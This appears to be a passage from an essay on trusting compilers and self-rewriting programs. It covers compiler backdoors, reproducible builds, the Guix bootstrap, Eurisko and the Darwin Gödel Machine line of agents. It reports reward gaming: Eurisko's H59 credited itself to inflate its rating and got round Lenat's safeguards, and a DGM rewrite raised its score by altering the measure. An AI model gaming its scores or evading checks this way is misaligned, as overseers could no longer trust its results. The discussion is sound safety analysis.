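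How good this test is depends on where T came from. If somebody built T with an ancestor of A, both could contain the same alteration. T can also fail without any attack. GCC 13.3.0 would be a poor choice of T for testing Clang, given what it did to LLVM, though it would probably cause a false alarm rather than a false match. The test also doesn't check whether s itself is any good, so a back door written openly in the source passes, as does an ordinary bug.

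### Builds that other people can repeat

A build is reproducible if anyone who follows the same instructions, with the same source and tools, gets the same file bit for bit. Other people can then check that a published program came from the published source. If builds had been reproducible, someone with Apple's own Xcode could have rebuilt an app made with XcodeGhost and noticed that the results differed. The check doesn't detect Thompson's alteration if everyone rebuilds with the same altered compiler, because they all get the same altered program.

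Reproducibility can conflict with speed. GCC has a build mode that first produces a compiler that counts how often each part of its own code runs, then uses the counts to optimize the final compiler. Liska (2022) found that two such builds at SUSE gave different counts even with address randomization switched off, because many of GCC's hash tables still depend on memory addresses. Items collide in the tables differently on each run, so the code that handles collisions runs a different number of times. Liska called it unrealistic to expect the same memory layout every time. In an ordinary program, a small error in the counts only makes the program slightly slower, but here the differences change the compiler's own machine code, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly.

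### Starting from 357 bytes

Diverse double-compiling keeps the existing binary and tests it. Another approach is to stop using that binary. Something still has to compile the first compiler, so the aim is to make the starting point small enough for a person to read.

Guix is a package manager and Linux distribution that describes how to build every package from source. *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) reports that Guix used to start from about 250 MB of ready-made binaries, including GCC, a shell and the C library, which were "next to impossible" to inspect. In 2019 Guix replaced GCC and some related tools, which cut the total to about 120 MB, and a further reduction brought it to about 60 MB. In 2023 Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced a graph of more than 22,000 packages that begins with a 357-byte program.

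The 357-byte program `hex0` turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and ignores comments. For example, a source line containing `58` and a comment explaining that instruction becomes the single byte `0x58`. A patient reader can compare the whole source with the binary by hand, and Guix's manual argues that this makes it fair to count the binary as source.

From there each tool builds a slightly more capable one. `hex0` builds `hex1`, and several steps later the chain produces M2-Planet, a simple C compiler. M2-Planet builds Mes, which includes another C compiler. Mes builds a version of tcc, which leads to GCC 2.95.3, a release from 2001, and after more steps to GCC 4.9.4 and the rest of the system. The programs at each step come from source that people can read, so the new compilers can't inherit a hidden fault from an old GCC binary.

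The chain takes a lot of work to maintain. It depends on old versions of programs because newer versions need more software to build. GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8 in 2013, and the GNU C library has required Python since 2018. The version of tcc in the chain needs 31 patches. GCC gained support for the newer RISC-V processors only in versions that need C++, so volunteers had to add it to GCC 4.6.5. In 2023 the full chain worked only on Intel-type processors, not yet on ARM or RISC-V.

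The 357-byte `hex0` is the root of the package graph, but a prebuilt 25 MiB copy of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, still runs the first build steps. That copy is about a tenth of the original 250 MB and some 70,000 times the size of `hex0`. The Guix project planned to remove Guile from some of the early tools, but Guile would still have run the builds. The kernel and the processor are also outside the chain, and Thompson's warning about microcode applies to them.

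Other projects still start from a binary. As of March 2026, Zig's build starts with a compiler in WebAssembly, a portable binary format, and translates it into C. This makes Zig easy to build on a new machine that has only a C compiler, and avoids having to keep a long chain of old versions working. But anyone who wants to know where the compiler came from has to trust or check the WebAssembly file.

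Reusing a compiler binary, like using a cache, avoids repeating the builds that led to it but preserves any errors they introduced. Guix repeats those builds when it bootstraps its compilers, but most of its users don't, because by default they download finished packages from a server. They can still check a package by rebuilding it and comparing the result with the server's copy, as long as the build is reproducible.

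## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves and test the result

A compiler that builds itself compiles changes that people wrote, but in a few experiments the program writes the changes to its own code. It then runs the new version and uses the results to decide which versions to build on. Nobody proves anything about the new version, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The experiments rely instead on the test measuring the right thing and on the program being unable to alter the test.

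### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976. The program used heuristics, rules of thumb of the form "if this holds, try that", to look for new ideas in fields such as set theory, chip design and a space-battle game. The journalist George Johnson compares each concept in Eurisko to a box with slots for information about it. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that heuristics had the same format as other concepts, so one heuristic could change another or create a new one. Each item had a slot called Worth, which held a rating from 0 to 1000 of how useful the item had been.

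One of Eurisko's heuristics was to generalize any rule that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to a rule called H12, replacing "and" with "or" in the rule's conditions. The new rule seemed relevant more often but never was, so Eurisko deleted it and added a rule against making that replacement in a heuristic's conditions.

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat watched it run and found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually moved a small "meta-level" of code to where the rest of the system could not modify it. His one-paragraph account has no figures on how well this worked.

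Many programs let all their parts write to a shared record, which is simple and usually harmless. Eurisko also used its shared record as evidence for deciding which rules to keep.

Eurisko also tried to optimize its own Lisp code. Lisp's EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while the faster EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory. If EQ succeeds, so does EQUAL, but not the other way round. One heuristic suggested trying EQ first and running EQUAL only if EQ failed. That is sound, and it saved time because of a flaw in that version of Lisp. Eurisko also replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its code. Most of these replacements caused bugs, though a few were improvements. Lenat also let Eurisko edit its main control loop, but its changes to the loop always caused bugs.

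Lenat did much of the testing himself. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he went through Eurisko's rules, removing bad ones and rewarding good ones. Eurisko's fleets won a national tournament of the space-battle game in 1981 and again in 1982, and he put his own share of the credit at 60%. Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the game's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. This was fine in the tournament, where the aim was to win under those rules. H59 exploited the rating system in much the same way, but the rating was only supposed to be a measure of something else.

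### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. The program is a coding agent, Python code that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit programs. The agent rewrites this code, including its tools and its instructions to the model, but doesn't change the model.

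The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains one simple agent. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have the best chance.
2. A separate language model, o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
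4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then more if it does well enough.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

A Gödel machine would never make a change expected to be harmful, but step 5 keeps agents that did worse. This turned out to be useful, because two ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark had scored lower than their parents.

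Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
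| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without self-modification, the system still achieved well over half of the gain on both benchmarks. The comparison slightly favors the full system, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. On Polyglot, three full runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's result there did not depend on one lucky run.

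When o1 suggested improvements, it had access to the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could have passed answers along. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and changes and found no sign of this. In a separate experiment, they saw a rewrite raise the score by altering the measure without solving the task.

### Later versions

An agent that solves tasks well may still be poor at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues published in late 2025, therefore chooses parents by the pooled results of each agent and its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true value of this kind of measure could simulate a Gödel machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate the value from test results, so it doesn't have the Gödel machine's guarantee. *Recursive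 Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, with a different language model from the original experiment.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence an agent sees before it rewrites itself. The agent may compare two records instead of seeing one failed attempt. These records show either its own attempts at two tasks or its own and another agent's attempts at the same task. The system raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same Python code.

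The most careful design is in a follow-up by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*. In the original system, people had written the procedure that suggests improvements, and the agents could not change it. The new system makes this procedure part of the program that rewrites itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each version five times and measured the final agents on separate test tasks. In one field, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, they wrote the reward function for training a simulated robot. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them:

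| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original system, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The gain in the first column is overstated, because the starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The full system's lead over the version adapted by hand is not statistically significant in either field. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system went from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's.

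A further experiment tested whether the agents had become better at making improvements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the part that writes changes from the evolved agents, kept it fixed, and used it to improve a new agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best new agents had a median score of 0.620, compared with 0.0 when the original change-writing part did the same job, so the skill carried over to a new field. But when they let the whole system keep rewriting itself for 200 rounds, evolved agents reached 0.640 and the original agent 0.610, not a significant difference. They say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

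### What the programs could not change

In both systems, people fixed the language model, the tasks and the scoring. In the main experiments, they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did so because letting the rule evolve might require far more computing. The later paper also cites stability and safety.

The experiments test every version of these self-rewriting programs on a benchmark that the programs cannot edit. The benchmark plays the same role as the fixed verifier in Fallenstein and Soares's model. It makes the scores of different versions comparable, so an agent's own checks need not be reliable. For example, some of the evolved agents attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt. If a rewrite makes that choice worse, the benchmark score should drop. Because the benchmark is fixed, the results provide no evidence about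 what would happen if a program could rewrite it too.

### Testing a new tester

Suppose a self-rewriting program could replace its scoring code with a faster version. An obvious check is to give the new code 300 answers known to be wrong. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers, the probability of it rejecting all 300 would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if it rejects them all, we can be fairly confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers like these.

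We need a source other than the old scoring code to establish that the 300 answers are wrong. If we relied on the old code, the check would show only that the new code gives the same results, including any mistakes.

Even a 1% error rate is serious, because a self-rewriting program builds on whatever its scoring code accepts. If it produces 100 bad versions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, and that version may become the parent of many others. The search can also select for kinds of mistake that the scoring code misses, which the 300 examples may not have included.

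Repeatedly selecting agents on the same tasks inflates the best score even if the scoring code is perfect. If 80 rewrites change nothing important and each new agent has a 20% chance of solving any task, the best of the 80 will typically score about 33% on 60 tasks by luck alone. This effect is too small to explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains, but the results show signs of it. Its best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the tasks used for selection and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. With so few tasks, some of the best agent's drop could also be chance.

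*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that a better score on a validation set (tasks set aside for choosing between versions) is good evidence only if the range of programs the agent can reach stays limited relative to the amount of data. An agent that can rewrite anything may keep extending that range while the number of tasks stays the same.

One remedy is to keep some tasks out of the search. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a system called AIDE² that accepts a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also separate the search for changes from the test that confirms them, and give each confirmation a share of a total error budget. If test number k approves a useless change with probability at most δₖ, the chance of ever approving one is at most

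δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + ...

The total stays below 5% with shares of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, however many changes the program proposes. But as the shares shrink, each test needs stronger evidence, so it takes either more tasks or rejects more real improvements. The bound also holds only if each test is valid given everything that happened before it, and a test may not be valid if the program has already adapted to its tasks.

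A rewrite can also change the situations the agent faces later. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a method that corrects for this and rejects changes in uncertain cases. It does not prove that the whole method is safe when the program proposing the changes can exploit any slack in the tests.

### Tests where proofs are unavailable

Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose testing because they think it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to such an agent are beneficial. Whether a new tool helps depends on how a particular language model uses it, and their results support this. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent's code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, but o3-mini's only from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, code evolved there with o3-mini raised two other models' scores by little more than one point each. A theorem about the Python code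 probably could not have predicted these results.

The main argument against testing is that the evidence applies only to the version tested. A benchmark score describes one agent, with one model, on tasks like those in the benchmark, so each rewrite has to be tested again. An error budget limits the total risk but doesn't remove the need to retest. A general proof about a successor's method would also cover rewrites that nobody has written yet.

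Tests are also poor at ruling out rare failures. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, one needs about three million trials without a failure. A benchmark of 60 tasks cannot show anything close to the reliability that Fallenstein and Soares wanted from formal logic.

Some optimizations can be checked partly by proof and partly by testing. In Eurisko's case, a short proof shows that trying EQ before EQUAL never changes the answer. Lenat had to run the code to find out that this saved time, because the speedup depended on a flaw in that version of Lisp. But most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rewrites were meant to change what the agent does, so they could not be checked by proving that its behaviour stayed the same.
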